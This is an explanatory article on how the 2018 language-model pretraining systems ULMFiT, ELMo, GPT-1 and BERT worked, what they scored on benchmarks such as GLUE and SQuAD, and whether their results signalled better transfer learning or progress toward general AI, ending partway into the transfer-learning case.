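# How the 2018 language-model pretraining results were read: better transfer learning or a path to general AI

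## Language processing before 2018 and the question the new results raised

Natural language processing (NLP) is the research field that builds and studies computer systems for human language, such as those that translate, answer questions, sort documents by topic or judge whether a review is favourable. In 2018, four systems, ULMFiT, ELMo, GPT-1 and BERT, changed how people in the field worked. Each began as a network that learned to predict words in ordinary text. Researchers then adapted it to other language tasks, where it scored higher than systems designed specifically for those tasks. It is harder to settle what these results meant.

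### Language models

A language model is a system that assigns probabilities to words given the words around or before them. Take the sentence "The food was delicious". A model that works from left to right spreads a total probability of 1 over its whole vocabulary at each step, and the right word gets some share of it. With invented numbers:

| Words so far | Next word | Probability |
|---|---|---|
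| (start of sentence) | The | 0.08 |
| The | food | 0.002 |
| The food | was | 0.15 |
| The food was | delicious | 0.04 |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives the probability of the whole sentence, here about one in a million. Perplexity, the usual measure of how badly a language model predicts text, is *P* to the power of −1/*n* for a text of *n* words with probability *P*. Here it is about 32, which means that predicting each word was roughly as hard as picking among 32 equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

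Manning's *History of Natural Language Processing*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, traces language models from Andrey Markov's 1913 study of consonants and vowels in Pushkin, through Claude Shannon's information theory in 1948, to Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM, which named the modern concept in 1975. Engineers used language models inside other products, such as spelling correctors. Given "versatile acress whose", a corrector has to choose between "actress" and "across". In Manning's figures, "actress" follows "versatile" with probability 0.0019 and "across" with probability 0.000092, and once the next word, "whose", is included, "actress" is some 3,400 times more likely. Manning writes that people did not consider this technology a pathway to artificial intelligence and looked instead to models of memory, planning and abstract reasoning. He already knew about GPT-4 when he wrote this,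 so it is a recollection and not a record from the time.

Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs*, counted mentions of language models in the papers of major NLP conferences and found them in 35% of papers at one 2020 meeting and 84% at another in late 2023. The models that authors meant by "language model" also changed over those years. In 2018 the term still meant a word predictor, usually one component among several.

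### Word vectors and the usual practice

Up to 2017 most NLP systems started from word vectors. A word vector is a fixed list of numbers that stands for a word and is learned from the words that appear near it. The best-known method, word2vec, came from Google in January 2013. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) removed the computationally demanding middle layer from earlier neural language models and kept a very simple prediction task. In one version the program tries to predict a word's neighbours, up to ten on either side, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each error. Words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors. Arithmetic on the vectors also captures relations between words. For example, "King" minus "Man" plus "Woman" gives a vector closest to that of "Queen". Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher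 and Christopher Manning published the other widely used set, GloVe, in 2014. Its vectors come from counts of how often words occur together.

Accuracy on a test of such analogies already depended on the size of the word vectors and the training text. It rose from 13.4% with 50 numbers per vector and 24 million words of text to 50.4% with 600 numbers per vector and 783 million words. Mikolov and colleagues noted that enlarging only the vectors or only the text brought diminishing returns, so both had to grow.

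In The Gradient's *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived* (2018), the researcher Sebastian Ruder describes the standard method before 2018. A team with a new task downloaded ready-made vectors and put them in the first layer of a neural network. The weights in the layers above started as random numbers, and the team trained them on labelled examples of that one task. Ruder writes that the vectors improved results by two or three percentage points on most tasks with little training data.

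Word vectors gave each word a single vector whatever the sentence, so the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money shared one. *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses this ambiguity to explain why later systems computed vectors from context. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* that word vectors also ignore word order, and that nobody can get "Air Canada" by combining the meanings of "Air" and "Canada". Systems therefore had to learn how words combine entirely from the labelled examples.

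Transfer learning means using what a model learned on one task or dataset to do better on another. Word vectors are a modest case of it. In a more ambitious version, researchers first train a model on a large general body of text, which is called pretraining, and then train it further on labelled examples of one task, which is called fine-tuning. If a model does a task with no training examples of it, researchers call the performance zero-shot.

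Computer vision researchers had transferred whole networks in this way for years, but in language the approach had mostly failed. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) described attempts at general-purpose transfer as having seen "only very limited success". *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018), which introduced ULMFiT, attributed the failures to the training methods rather than the idea itself. In its account, language models overfitted small datasets, and fine-tuning erased what they had learned before.

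### LSTMs and transformers

The network above the word vectors was often an LSTM, short for long short-term memory. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far. At each word, learned "gates" set how much of the old summary to keep and how much of the new word to add. Ruder gives the example of completing the sentence "The service was poor, but the food was". To predict "delicious", a model has to use "poor" and "but". An LSTM must retain information about "poor" through four updates before using it, and in a film review it may have to retain information about a word through hundreds.

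A transformer, a design from 2017, replaces this relay with attention as its central operation. Christopher Manning outlines how it works in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning* (2022). At each position, the network computes a weighted average of the vectors at other positions, with the largest weights on those that best match what the current position calls for. "Poor" is then one step from the gap, however many words separate them. The network repeats this operation through many layers. A transformer is also faster to train on large collections of text because it can process all the words of a training text at once, whereas an LSTM has to take them in turn. ULMFiT and ELMo used LSTMs, while GPT-1 and BERT used transformers.

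### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of scored test items that researchers use to compare systems. Four benchmarks come up repeatedly in the argument over the 2018 results.

SNLI and MultiNLI test natural language inference, the task of saying whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built SNLI from photo captions (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015). They showed paid online workers a caption without its photo and asked for three new sentences: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one definitely false. This produced 570,152 sentence pairs. In one pair, the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport".

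SNLI's captions describe simple visible scenes, and by 2017 the best systems were within a few points of human accuracy on it. Williams and colleagues therefore collected MultiNLI, 433,000 pairs from ten kinds of English, including fiction, government reports and telephone calls. Five of the ten appear only in the test and development data, so systems are also tested on styles missing from their training data. A model that scored 86.7% on SNLI scored about 72% on MultiNLI, although human annotators agreed almost equally often on both.

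*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) tests reading comprehension with 107,785 questions that workers wrote about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles. The answer is always a stretch of the passage itself, which makes the test easier than it may sound, since a system need only find the right words. For example, one passage says that precipitation "falls under gravity", and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity". The score, called F1, measures the overlap between the words of a system's answer and those of the reference answer. People scored 86.8% and the paper's own model scored 51.0%.

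GLUE, which appeared in April 2018, combines nine existing tasks, including MultiNLI and a reworked SQuAD, under one average score. The tasks range from judging whether a sentence is grammatical to spotting paraphrases and identifying what a pronoun refers to. Some have hundreds of thousands of training examples and one has 634. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) chose the mix so that training a separate model from scratch for each task would not be competitive. So a high GLUE score is almost by design good evidence of successful transfer. It is weaker evidence of broader ability, because all nine tasks are short classification or rating problems on one or two English sentences.

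### Forerunners

Researchers were already pretraining whole networks on raw text before 2018. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) trained LSTMs to judge whether film reviews were favourable. Their network got 13.5% of test reviews wrong when it started from random weights, and 10% when it started from word2vec vectors. Training it first to predict the next word cut the error to 7.64% according to their results table, though their text gives 8.98%. Training it first to read a passage and then reproduce it cut the error to 7.24%, slightly better than the previous record of 7.42%. Ruder credits the paper with first proposing language-model pretraining, but it did not single out word prediction as the best way to pretrain. On a second, smaller set of reviews, adding 7.9 million unlabelled Amazon film reviews to the pretraining cut the error from 20.3% to 16.7%. Howard and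 Ruder later objected that the method needed millions of documents from the same field as the task, which severely limited its use.

In April 2017, OpenAI reported finding a "sentiment neuron" in a language model. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) describes an LSTM variant trained for a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews, only to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character). One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although the pretraining data had no sentiment labels. A classifier using that unit alone reached 92.3% accuracy on film reviews, compared with 92.9% using all 4,096. Radford and colleagues called it an open question why the concept emerged so cleanly. The ability was narrow. The model did poorly at comparing the meanings of image captions, and its accuracy on reviews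 of businesses barely improved however many labelled examples it was given. To address these limits, they proposed training a better and larger model on a wider mix of text.

CoVe followed in August. McCann, Bradbury and colleagues (2017), in *Learned in Translation*, trained an LSTM to translate English into German, kept the half that processes the English, and fed its output, the CoVe vectors, to other systems alongside GloVe vectors. On SQuAD, a system with random word vectors scored 65.4, GloVe raised it to 76.0, and adding CoVe raised it to 79.5. On SNLI, GloVe improved on random vectors by more than five points, and CoVe added only 0.2. Larger training sets for the translator generally helped, but unlike raw text, they were limited to sentences that humans had already translated, and even the largest set had only about 7 million pairs.

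### The systems of 2018 and two readings of them

The four systems then arrived within ten months:

- January: ULMFiT, in which Howard and Ruder pretrained an LSTM on Wikipedia and fine-tuned it to classify texts.
- February: ELMo, from Matthew Peters and colleagues in *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), which gives other systems word vectors that vary with the sentence.
- June: GPT-1, a transformer that Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, pretrained on unlabelled text and fine-tuned for each task. The copy of OpenAI's announcement on Longterm Wiki bears the date June 11.
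- October: BERT, in which Google researchers pretrained a transformer to use the words on both sides of a gap. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, reported record results on eleven tasks.

One reading is that transfer learning had finally begun to work for language, because pretraining gave each task a far better starting point than word vectors could. Practitioners would download a pretrained model and fine-tune it for their own task. The other reading is that the results were an early step toward general AI, a system able to do most of the intellectual work people do. On this view, predicting text well draws on grammar, facts and reasoning, so larger models trained on more text might keep gaining abilities that nobody had trained them for.

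## How ELMo, ULMFiT, GPT-1 and BERT worked and what they scored

Both readings start from the same experiments, in which four teams pretrained networks on different texts with different prediction exercises and reused them in different ways. ELMo's developers used a feature-based approach, keeping the pretrained network fixed and feeding its output to a separate system for each task. The ULMFiT, GPT-1 and BERT teams used fine-tuning, adding a small output layer to the pretrained network and then training all of it further.

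### ELMo

ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models) computes each word's vector from the whole sentence, so "bank" no longer has the same vector in "river bank" and "bank loan".

The developers trained two LSTM language models together on the 1B Word Benchmark, a collection of about 30 million sentences in shuffled order. The forward model reads a sentence from the left and predicts each next word. The backward model reads from the right and predicts each preceding word. For a sentence of *n* words, w₁ to wₙ, training maximizes

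Σₜ [ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁) + log p(wₜ | wₜ₊₁ … wₙ) ]

At every position *t*, the sum adds the logarithms of the probabilities that the forward and backward models assign to the correct word. The models share their input vectors and output layer but have separate LSTMs, so neither model's running summary includes words from the other side of the position. ELMo combines the two directions only afterward, by joining the models' outputs end to end.

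ELMo's perplexity averaged 39.7 across its forward and backward language models. A larger forward-only model had already reached 30.0, but ELMo's developers halved that model's dimensions so that systems using ELMo would need less computation.

Each word ends up with three vectors. The lowest comes from the word's spelling alone, which lets ELMo handle words that never occurred in training. The other two come from the two LSTM layers above it. ELMo combines them as

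ELMoₜ = γ Σⱼ sⱼ hₜⱼ

Here hₜⱼ is the vector for the word at position *t* in layer *j*, where *j* goes from 0 (spelling) to 2 (the top LSTM layer). The weights s₀, s₁ and s₂, which are positive and add up to 1, set how much each layer contributes, and γ scales the result. The task system learns the weights and γ from its own labelled examples, so a grammatical task can weight the layers differently from a task about meaning. Suppose the first entries of the three vectors are 0.4, 1.0 and −0.2, the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and γ is 2. The first entry of the ELMo vector is 2 × (0.08 + 0.50 − 0.06) = 1.04.

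To use ELMo, a team attached the ELMo vector to each ordinary word vector at the input of its existing system and left the rest of the system unchanged. For most tasks, ELMo's developers also trained the language model for one extra pass over the task's text, without the labels, before freezing it. On SNLI, this cut perplexity on the captions from 72.1 to 16.8 and raised accuracy on the development data from 88.9% to 89.5%.

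*Deep contextualized word representations* reports results on six tasks, each with a strong existing system as the baseline:

| Task | Baseline | With ELMo | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 81.1 | 85.8 | 24.9% |
| Natural language inference (SNLI) | 88.0 | 88.7 | 5.8% |
| Working out who did what to whom | 81.4 | 84.6 | 17.2% |
| Linking phrases that refer to the same thing | 67.2 | 70.4 | 9.8% |
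| Finding names of people, places and organizations | 90.15 | 92.22 | 21% |
| Rating film reviews on a five-level scale | 51.4 | 54.7 | 6.8% |

The paper's text reports error reductions of 6 to 20%, a slightly narrower range than in its table. All six results were records, though on SNLI ELMo beat the previous best single system by only 0.1 points. On SQuAD, ELMo improved its baseline by 4.7 points, whereas CoVe, which uses vectors from a translation system, had improved a similar baseline by 1.8.

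The developers also tested what information each layer contained. A simple classifier identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first LSTM layer (97.3%) than from the second (96.8%). The second layer was better for picking the right dictionary sense of a word, scoring 69.0 against the first layer's 67.4. GloVe's nearest neighbours to "play" were words such as "playing", "game" and "players". With ELMo's network, "play" in a sentence about baseball was closest to its use in another sentence about a fielder's play, and "play" in a sentence about Broadway was closest to its use in one about actors. Mixing the layers contributed only a small part of the improvement. On SQuAD's development data, the baseline scored 80.8, adding the top layer alone raised the score to 84.7, and using the learned mixture raised it to 85.2.

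ELMo also reduced the labelled data and training that a task needed. Without ELMo, the system for working out who did what to whom took 486 passes through its training data to reach its best score. It beat that score on the tenth pass when ELMo was added. The version with ELMo did about as well with 1% of the labelled examples as the version without it did with 10%.

### ULMFiT

Howard and Ruder wanted to reuse the whole network, as computer vision researchers did, so that nobody would have to design a separate system for each task. They started from a regular three-layer LSTM with no attention and built a text classifier in three stages:

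1. They pretrained the network to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words.
2. They continued next-word training on the text of the target task, for example film reviews, without using the labels.
3. They added two small layers that output a label and trained the result on the labelled examples.

When Howard and Ruder trained all the layers on film reviews in the ordinary way, the error rate was lowest after the first pass through the data, then rose as the network overfitted and lost what it had learned in pretraining. They used three techniques to prevent this. Two adjust the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the third controls which layers are trained.

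*Discriminative fine-tuning* gives each layer its own learning rate, equal to the rate of the layer above divided by 2.6. If the top layer has a rate of 0.01, the next has 0.0038 and the one below that 0.0015. Lower layers tend to hold general knowledge about language, so they should change least.

*Slanted triangular learning rates* raise the learning rate linearly for the first tenth of training and then lower it slowly for the rest. With a peak of 0.01 and 1,000 training steps, the rate rises from 0.0003 to 0.01 in the first 100 steps and falls back over the remaining 900. The network moves quickly to a region of weights that suits the task and then refines the weights.

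*Gradual unfreezing* applies to the last stage. The first pass through the labelled data trains only the top layer, and each later pass unfreezes one more layer until all of them are training.

ULMFiT set records on six classification datasets. Its error rate on IMDb film reviews was 4.6%, against 5.9% for the previous best system and 8.2% for CoVe. On news topics (the AG dataset) it was 5.01% against 6.57%, and on two-way classification of Yelp reviews it was 2.16% against 2.64%. These reductions range from 18 to 24%. Howard and Ruder give that range for "the majority of datasets", but their tables show it on only three of the six. Errors fell by 2 to 8% on the other three, and on one of those, which involved sorting questions by type, the difference was not statistically significant. These results also come from averaging a forward and a backward model. A single model had an error rate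 of 5.3% on IMDb.

The experiments with few labels were stronger evidence for transfer. On film reviews, ULMFiT with 100 labelled examples matched a network trained from scratch on ten times as many, and on news stories it matched one trained on twenty times as many. When it could also use the task's unlabelled text in the second stage (50,000 reviews or 100,000 news stories), it matched networks trained from scratch on 100 times as many labelled reviews and 50 times as many labelled news stories.

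Howard and Ruder then removed parts of the procedure and measured the error on held-out training data, an experiment that researchers call an ablation:

| Procedure | IMDb (25,000 reviews) | Question types (5,500 questions) | AG (120,000 news stories) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three stages | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |
| No pretraining on Wikipedia | 5.63 | 10.67 | 5.52 |
| No language-model training on the task's text | 6.99 | 6.38 | 6.09 |
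| Classifier trained from scratch | 9.93 | 13.36 | 6.81 |

Pretraining on Wikipedia helped most on the small set of questions, which had the least labelled data. Leaving it out nearly doubled the error there. For the two larger datasets, the second stage mattered more than the first. Most of ULMFiT's gain on film reviews therefore seems to have come from predicting words in film reviews, much as in Dai and Le's 2015 experiments.

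ULMFiT classified single documents. Howard and Ruder thought tasks with more complex interactions, such as inference and question answering, might need new ways to pretrain and fine-tune.

### GPT-1

GPT-1 handled such tasks by turning each one into a single stretch of text. It was a 12-layer transformer pretrained on BooksCorpus, a collection of more than 7,000 unpublished novels and other books. Radford and colleagues chose books for their long unbroken passages. ELMo's corpus was about the same size, but its sentences were shuffled, so a model trained on it could not learn how one sentence relates to the next.

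The pretraining objective was ordinary next-word prediction, applied to tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Training maximizes

L₁ = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ … uᵢ₋₁)

where uᵢ is the token at position *i* and *k* is the number of earlier tokens that the model may use. To stop the network from looking up the answer, attention at each position covers only that position and the ones before it.

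For fine-tuning, Radford and colleagues added an output layer that turns the network's final vector into probabilities for the possible labels. L₂ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the correct labels over the training examples. Because they found that continued word prediction sometimes helped, they maximized both together:

L₃ = L₂ + λL₁

L₁ is now computed on the text of the task, and λ sets how much word prediction counts relative to getting the label right. They used λ = 0.5. (Reversing the signs gives the same expression as a loss to be minimized.)

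One inference example from SNLI pairs the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" with the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport". The input is a single sequence of a start marker, the seven words of the premise, a delimiter, the six words of the hypothesis, and an end marker. If every word is one token, that makes 16 positions. Attention can connect "men" to "males" and "sport" to "soccer" directly, so the system needs no special component for comparing two sentences.

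The vector at the end marker is the only one that draws on the full sequence. The output layer multiplies that vector's 768 numbers by a grid of 3 × 768 weights to produce three scores, which it converts to probabilities. Suppose these are 0.90 for entailment, 0.08 for neutral and 0.02 for contradiction. Entailment is correct, so this pair contributes log 0.90, or about −0.11, to L₂. The network also predicts each word of the pair from the words before it, and half of that log-probability is added to L₂ to give the total, L₃. Training adjusts all the weights to raise L₃. Apart from the vectors for the markers, the new task adds only the 2,304 weights in the output layer to a network of about 110 million.

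Other tasks needed different layouts. When the task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, the sentences had no natural order, so Radford and colleagues ran both orders through the network and added the resulting vectors. For multiple-choice questions, they joined the passage and question to each candidate answer, scored each combination and compared the scores.

GPT-1 set records on nine of twelve datasets. Some of the gains were large:

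- On the Story Cloze Test, which asks for the right ending to a short story, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 86.5%.
- On RACE, reading questions from Chinese school examinations in English, it rose from 53.3% to 59.0%.
- On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, the score rose from 35.0 to 45.4.

The gain on MultiNLI was smaller, from 80.6% to 82.1%. GPT-1 scored below the previous best on one paraphrase dataset, on film-review sentiment, and on RTE, an inference dataset with about 2,500 examples. Its RTE score was 56.0%, compared with the previous best of 61.7%. Its GLUE score was 72.8, up from the previous best of 68.9.

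To measure what pretraining contributed, Radford and colleagues trained the same transformer directly on each labelled task, starting from random weights. The average over eight tasks fell from 74.7 to 59.9. The two largest drops were on tasks with fewer than 10,000 labelled examples each. The score for rating how similar two sentences are fell from 82.0 to 30.9, and the CoLA score fell from 45.4 to 18.9. On MultiNLI, which has hundreds of thousands of examples, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 75.7%. RTE is also a small task, but accuracy there fell only from 56.0% to 53.8%, and both scores are close to the 50% that guessing would give.

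Replacing the transformer with an LSTM, pretrained in the same way, lowered the average to 69.1. On these tasks, pretraining added 14.8 points to the average, and using a transformer instead of an LSTM added 5.6. The comparison probably overstates the transformer's advantage, since the LSTM had a single layer. Dropping word prediction from fine-tuning raised the average slightly, to 75.0, so the combined objective was not the source of GPT-1's success. It helped on most of the larger datasets and hurt on most of the smaller ones.

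Radford and colleagues also tested the pretrained model on a few tasks without fine-tuning. This side experiment is relevant mainly to the reading of the 2018 results as a path to general AI.

### BERT

BERT kept GPT-1's general procedure but changed what the network learned to predict. Most tasks had only a few thousand to a few hundred thousand labelled examples, and *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) presented BERT as an answer to that shortage.

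The BERT paper criticized GPT-1 for reading in only one direction. But a transformer with attention in both directions cannot learn from ordinary next-word prediction, because it can get the answer from the vectors for other words. If the network has to predict "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", the vector for "is" takes in information from "hairy" at the first layer. At the second layer, the network can recover the answer from that vector.

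BERT avoids the leak by hiding words from the input, as in a fill-in-the-blank test. The training program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the network has to predict the original token at each of those positions from everything around it. If the program picks "hairy", it does one of three things:

- 80% of the time it replaces the word with a special mask symbol.
- 10% of the time it substitutes a random word, which might give "my dog is apple".
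- 10% of the time it leaves "hairy" in place.

In a sequence of 512 tokens, the program therefore picks about 77, masks about 61, and treats about eight in each of the other two ways. The rule exists because the mask symbol never appears in a real task. If every target were a mask, the network might learn to produce useful vectors only at masks. Since any word might be a target or a substitute, it has to keep a good representation of every position. The exact proportions mattered little after fine-tuning. MultiNLI accuracy was 84.3% with masks alone and 84.2% with the 80/10/10 rule. The rule mattered more when the developers froze the network and used its vectors to find names, where the score was 94.9 with the rule and 94.0 with masks alone.

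BERT was also trained on next-sentence prediction, which was meant to teach it relations between sentences. It received two stretches of text and had to judge whether the second followed the first in the original document. For example, "He bought a gallon of milk" plausibly follows "The man went to the store", but "Penguins are flightless birds" does not. In half the pairs the second text was the real continuation, and in the other half it was chosen at random. BERT learned to classify 97 to 98% of the pairs correctly.

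Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT on BooksCorpus (800 million words) and English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words). They built a smaller version the size of GPT-1, with 12 layers and 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and a larger one with 24 layers and 340 million parameters. Each took four days to pretrain on Google's specialized chips, 16 for the smaller version and 64 for the larger. Reproducing any of the paper's results from the pretrained model took at most a few hours on a graphics processor.

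For sentence classification, BERT's output layer uses the vector at a special marker that begins every input. On SQuAD, fine-tuning adds just two new vectors, *S* for the start of an answer and *E* for its end. If Tᵢ is the network's final vector for the word at position *i*, the score for an answer running from position *i* to position *j* is

S·Tᵢ + E·Tⱼ, with j ≥ i

The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The system returns the stretch of the passage with the highest score. Earlier SQuAD systems had elaborate components for matching the question to the passage. In BERT, the question and passage entered the network as one sequence, so its ordinary attention layers did the matching.

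The larger BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE and 86.7% on MultiNLI, compared with 72.8 and 82.1% for GPT-1. Part of this lead came from the larger BERT's size. The smaller BERT, which was the same size as GPT-1, beat it by 4.5 points (79.6 to 75.1) on an average that leaves out one faulty GLUE task. The larger BERT scored 82.1 on the same average.

On SQuAD 1.1, a combination of seven BERT models that had also trained on a second question-answering dataset reached an F1 of 93.2. Human performance was listed as 91.2 on the leaderboard and 86.8 in the original SQuAD paper. A single BERT model with the same extra training scored 91.8, slightly above the leaderboard's human score. On SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that the passage does not answer, BERT raised the record by about five points to 83.1, still below the human score of 89.5.

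Later work did not find that next-sentence prediction helped. Devlin and colleagues had reported that removing it lowered accuracy on a question-matching task from 88.4% to 84.9%, with smaller losses elsewhere. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, rebuilt the smaller BERT on the same text and found that removing it made no difference or helped slightly. On MultiNLI, their version scored 84.0% with next-sentence prediction and 84.7% without it. They suggested that the original test might have removed next-sentence prediction while still feeding the network pairs of text segments. They also concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained". With more careful tuning, their rebuilt version scored about 90.4 on SQuAD, two points more than the original. A gap of a point or two between 2018 systems is therefore weak evidence that one design was better than another.

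### Left-to-right training against masking

GPT-1 and BERT differed in more than direction. BERT trained on about four times as much text and processed four times as many words per training step, and its developers chose a fine-tuning learning rate for each task. To separate direction from the rest, Devlin and colleagues trained a left-to-right model with the smaller BERT's size, data and settings. The results are on development data:

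| Version | SQuAD (F1) | MultiNLI | Paraphrase (MRPC) | Film-review sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 110 million parameters | 88.5 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 |
| Without next-sentence prediction | 87.9 | 83.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 |
| Left-to-right, without next-sentence prediction | 77.8 | 82.1 | 77.5 | 92.1 |
| The same, plus a new two-way LSTM on top | 84.9 | 82.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 |

On SQuAD the left-to-right model scored 77.8 and BERT scored 88.5. An example shows why processing text in one direction hurts on this task. Suppose the question is "When did the tunnel open?" and the passage is "The bridge opened in 1932. In 1992 the tunnel opened." A left-to-right model computes its vector for "1992" from the question and the passage up to that point, so the vector can't include the later words "the tunnel opened", which identify 1992 as the answer. BERT computes its vector for "1992" from the whole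 passage.

This comparison gave researchers a reason beyond leaderboard scores to think BERT's design was better than GPT's. BERT and the left-to-right model had the same training data and network size, so neither could explain the gap between them. The left-to-right model also scored 82.1% on MultiNLI, the same as GPT-1's test score, even though it had trained on far more text. A researcher reading the paper in October 2018 could reasonably conclude that left-to-right prediction was a handicap and that masking removed it.

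The conclusion held for the tasks in the table, but the size of the left-to-right model's disadvantage depended heavily on the task. On SQuAD, about 0.6 points of the gap came from next-sentence prediction and the other 10.1 from reading only left to right. Adding a new two-way LSTM during fine-tuning recovered 7.1 of those 10.1 points. Much of the gap therefore arose because the model, when answering, processed each passage word without access to the words after it. Poorer learning during left-to-right pretraining accounted for less. On film-review sentiment, where the final vector covers the full text in either design, the left-to-right model scored half a point lower.

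A much larger comparison has since confirmed the general pattern. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2025) compared 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. All of them could use context from both sides during fine-tuning, which removes the disadvantage in the tunnel example. Masked training still did better on most tasks, with the widest gap in question answering. Left-to-right training had advantages that the 2018 ablation did not show. It was ahead early in training, matched or beat masking at labelling individual words, and was less sensitive to the choice of learning rate. For a fixed amount of computing, training left to right first and then switching to masking worked best.

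The 2018 evidence favoured BERT because that year's benchmarks tested the abilities that masking improves. None of the tasks in Devlin and colleagues' ablation required generating text. A left-to-right model can generate text by predicting a word, adding it to the input and repeating, but BERT has no comparably easy way to do so. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained matching pairs of BERT-style and GPT-style models on up to 2 trillion tokens. The BERT-style models were better at classification and at finding relevant documents, but worse at generating text. Weller and colleagues say the field later moved to GPT-style models because of their ability to generate text.

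### Frozen features against fine-tuning

GPT-1 and BERT kept training the pretrained network on each task, but freezing it could be almost as accurate. Devlin and colleagues tried both methods with the smaller BERT on finding names in news stories. Fine-tuning scored 96.4 on the development data, while freezing BERT and feeding the vectors from its top four layers to a new LSTM scored 96.1.

Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019), in *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, compared freezing the pretrained model with fine-tuning it, using ELMo and BERT on seven datasets. The two methods scored within one point of each other on finding names and judging sentiment. On tasks with two sentences, the better method depended on the model. ELMo did better frozen, scoring 79.6% on MultiNLI against 76.4% with fine-tuning. BERT scored 84.6% either way on MultiNLI, but did much better on paraphrases with fine-tuning, 84.8%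 against 78.1%.

"To Tune or Not to Tune?" suggested that a pretrained network fine-tunes well when its pretraining resembles the task, as BERT's pretraining on pairs of text segments resembles tasks that compare two sentences. The type of network probably mattered too. ELMo's LSTM reads two sentences in turn and has trouble comparing them word by word, while BERT's transformer makes such comparisons in every layer. Removing a component that let a fine-tuned ELMo compare the sentences lowered its score for rating their similarity from 80.2 to 38.5.

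Their experiment also allows a cleaner comparison of what the two networks had learned. With both networks frozen and their outputs fed into the same MultiNLI system, replacing ELMo with BERT raised accuracy from 79.6% to 84.6%, so the gain did not come from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was more convenient, however, because most tasks needed only one network and a simple output layer, while frozen vectors required someone to design a capable task system to use them.

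### What was new in each system

All four had close predecessors. CoVe had already supplied word vectors that varied with the sentence, and in 2017 ELMo's lead author had taken such vectors from the top layer of a language model. ELMo added a learned mixture of all the layers, and its paper showed that one set of vectors could improve six quite different systems.

Dai and Le had fine-tuned a language model in 2015. Howard and Ruder added pretraining on general text from Wikipedia and a training procedure that kept the benefits of pretraining even with 100 labelled examples.

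OpenAI said GPT-1 built on Dai and Le's approach, extended ULMFiT to a wider range of tasks, and resembled ELMo but was "more task-agnostic". The transformer and next-word prediction already existed. GPT-1's new step was to fine-tune a pretrained transformer on natural-language inference, multiple-choice questions and sentence comparison with almost no change to the network, by rewriting each input as one sequence.

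Fill-in-the-blank tests date from 1953, and a 2016 system used LSTMs to predict a missing word from the words on both sides. BERT was the first to use masking to pretrain a deep transformer that combines left and right context in every layer. It also extended fine-tuning to tasks that require a prediction for each word, such as SQuAD, where left-to-right networks were weakest.

| | ELMo | ULMFiT | GPT-1 | BERT |
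|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Forward and backward LSTMs, two layers each | LSTM, three layers | Transformer, 12 layers | Transformer, 12 or 24 layers |
| Pretraining text | 1B Word Benchmark, about 30 million shuffled sentences | Wikipedia articles, 103 million words | BooksCorpus, about 800 million words | BooksCorpus and Wikipedia, 3.3 billion words |
| Pretraining task | Predict the next word and, separately, the previous word | Predict the next word | Predict the next token | Predict hidden tokens from both sides; judge whether two passages are consecutive |
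| What the new task receives | Vectors from a frozen network, for use in an existing system | The whole network, fine-tuned in stages | The whole network, fine-tuned, with the input as one sequence | The whole network, fine-tuned, with the input as one sequence |
| Main results | Records on six tasks; SQuAD F1 of 85.8 | Records on six classification datasets; 4.6% error on IMDb | Records on 9 of 12 datasets; GLUE 72.8 | Records on 11 tasks; GLUE 80.5; SQuAD F1 of 93.2 |

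## The case for reading the results as transfer learning

In July 2018, Sebastian Ruder argued in The Gradient that "NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived". ELMo, ULMFiT and GPT-1 were already out, and BERT followed three months later. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and networks trained to classify them had become the usual starting point for other work in computer vision. Ruder expected pretrained language models to play the same role in NLP. He had developed ULMFiT with Jeremy Howard, so he was partly arguing for his own work.

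His argument has four premises:

- Computer vision advanced because researchers could reuse networks trained on ImageNet.
- A good task for pretraining has millions of examples and is representative of the field's problems.
- Predicting words meets both conditions.
- ELMo, ULMFiT and GPT-1 had shown that networks trained to predict words do transfer.

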